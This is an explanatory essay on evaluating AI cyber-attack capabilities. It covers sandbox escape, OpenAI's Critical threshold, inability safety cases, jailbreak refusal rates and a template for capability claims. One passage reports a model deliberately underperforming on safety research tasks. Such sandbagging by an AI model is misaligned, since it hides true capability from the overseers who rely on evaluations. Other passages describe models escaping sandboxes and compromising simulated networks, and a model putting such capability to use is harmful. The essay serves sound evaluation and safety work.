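Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the predicted difficulty levels were at best a rough guide to what these models find difficult. It is therefore risky to conclude from the zero result on Elite challenges that the models' ability ends just above the Hard level. More elicitation might remove the causes of some of those failures.

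OpenAI's tests are a reason to take that possibility seriously. In one of Irregular's case studies, GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the browser's *sandbox*, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. The browsers and set-ups may have differed, but Irregular's results clearly didn't show the most the model could do.

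### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Developers use safety frameworks to decide in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
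- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Neither condition mentions a defender that responds. This omission matters less for the first condition, because a browser flaw exists whether or not anyone is watching the network. It matters more for the second, which concerns whole attacks, because their success depends heavily on who is defending. The Zero Energy runs are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra meets the second condition if a "hardened target" can be a well-configured network with nobody on duty, but much weaker evidence if the target has to include a competent security team.

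OpenAI didn't have to resolve this, since one condition is enough. Most of the evidence it describes for GPT-6 Astra is about finding and exploiting flaws, including a chain of flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

The conditions also give no success rate or number of attempts, so no confidence interval could settle whether a model meets them. If a framework set a threshold of 20%, 12 successes in 12 runs would put the agent above it, and no successes in 59 runs would put it below. No successes in 12 runs would leave the question open, because the confidence interval reaches 26%.

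In August 2026 OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra. It declined to make an inability claim, saying that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Whether a developer treats such a model as over or under the threshold while testing continues depends partly on whether it would rather risk unnecessary precautions or unjustified reassurance. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and on 1 September it concluded that the model met the threshold.

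### Arguing that an agent can't

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One way to make the case for an AI model is to argue that it can't cause the harm in question, even if someone wants it to. Such an inability argument has four steps:

1. **Harm model.** List the ways the harm could come about, who would be involved, and which steps each route requires.
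2. **Proxy tasks.** For every route, find a required step and build a test that is no harder than the real thing. Any agent that could cause the harm would then pass at least one of these tests.
3. **Elicitation.** Try hard enough to get the agent to pass that its failure reflects what it can do.
4. **Margin.** Show that the agent falls well short, so that luck, better tools or a modest improvement after release wouldn't close the gap.

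If all four steps hold, failure on every proxy task implies that the agent can't cause the harm. The third step is harder to establish when a model may be underperforming on purpose. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research tasks.

The argument can fail at its first step, the harm model, if the tester leaves out a counterpart. Suppose an intruder needs an employee's password, and an agent fails to get one in 59 runs on a simulated network that has no employees. With 95% confidence, its success rate there is below 5%. But suppose the network had 30 employees, each with a 10% chance of giving a password to a persuasive stranger. If their decisions are independent and nobody raises the alarm, an agent that asks all of them gets at least one password with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰,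 or 96%. The 59 runs are good evidence about a network without people, but the harm model left out the easiest route, which is to ask an employee.

The second step can go wrong if the defender in the proxy task is better than some real defenders. An agent that fails against an expert security team may still succeed against a company that reads its alarms once a week. Leaving out allies can also make the proxy harder than some real cases, because ten copies of an agent that share what they find may complete an attack that one copy can't.

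The margin doesn't solve this. In the example with two attacks, the best attack succeeds 60% of the time against hardening and 90% with no defence. A tester who measured 60% and added a generous 20 points for future improvements would get 80%, still 10 points below the agent's current success rate on an undefended network.

It therefore makes sense to build the proxy tasks around the counterparts that suit the agent best. The tester can switch off the alarms, start the agent inside the network, add people it might fool, and let it work with copies of itself. If the agent still fails, it is unlikely to succeed in a less helpful setting. The starting position that AISI accidentally created on Zero Energy would suit this purpose, although it is bad for measuring whether a model can get in from outside.

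Proxies can also overstate danger. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical steps. Writing a protocol is only part of what a person has to do, so success on that proxy doesn't show that they could cause the harm.

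The laboratory result also doesn't prove that a model can't help. If half the participants had a model, a trial of that size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an increase in the share who finished the work from 10% without a model to 20% with one.

Once a model passes the proxy tasks, its developer needs a different argument, usually that safeguards will stop people from using the capability or that defenders will stop the attack. Either argument needs evidence that the defence holds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded, and a person who learned from each refusal might do better. OpenAI also uses other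 safeguards, including programs that check for misuse and monitoring of higher-risk accounts, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

### A template for claims

A claim about a capability should give seven things. The last column fills them in for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

| Element | What to state | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model version, tools, safeguards, human help | Pre-release version, cyber safeguards off, no internet access, no human help |
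| Budget | The limit, and how much the agent used | Median use of 73.1 million tokens, $168 and 15.4 hours |
| Counterpart | Who or what could respond, and whether it could adapt | Automated endpoint protection, with nobody responding to alarms |
| What each side knew | Information and access at the start, and any practice beforehand | The agent had its objective and a connected machine, but no login credentials. AISI's review had missed the router error that let it reach internal services |
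| Outcome | The event that counted as success | Recovering the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research systems' administrator |
| Runs | Successes and attempts, with any exclusions | 12 of 12 |
| Interval | The range, and what it covers | 74% to 100%, for repeat runs on this network |

Carro and colleagues warn that evaluators may confuse the quality they care about with the metric they use to measure it. Recovering an administrator's password hash is a reasonable sign of control over the research systems, but it isn't the same as stealing the research or shutting the company down.

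CSIS would also consider who might use the capability and what they could already do without the model. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the Zero Energy result can't support a claim about that.

Most of these details won't fit in a headline, but the most important ones can. Engadget ran the story under "OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours". The five hours were the fastest of the 12 runs, as the article itself explains, and a reader of the headline would have no idea that the network had no security team. A better version would be:

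> GPT-6.2 Astra takes over simulated company network with no security team in 12 of 12 tests, typically in 15 hours

The same template works for failures. With invented numbers, a claim of inability might read:

> With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, the agent reached the file in 0 of 59 runs against a frozen AI defender that it had practised against. Its success rate against that defender, with the same preparation and token limit, is below 5% with 95% confidence. The testers didn't try other defenders or include employees.
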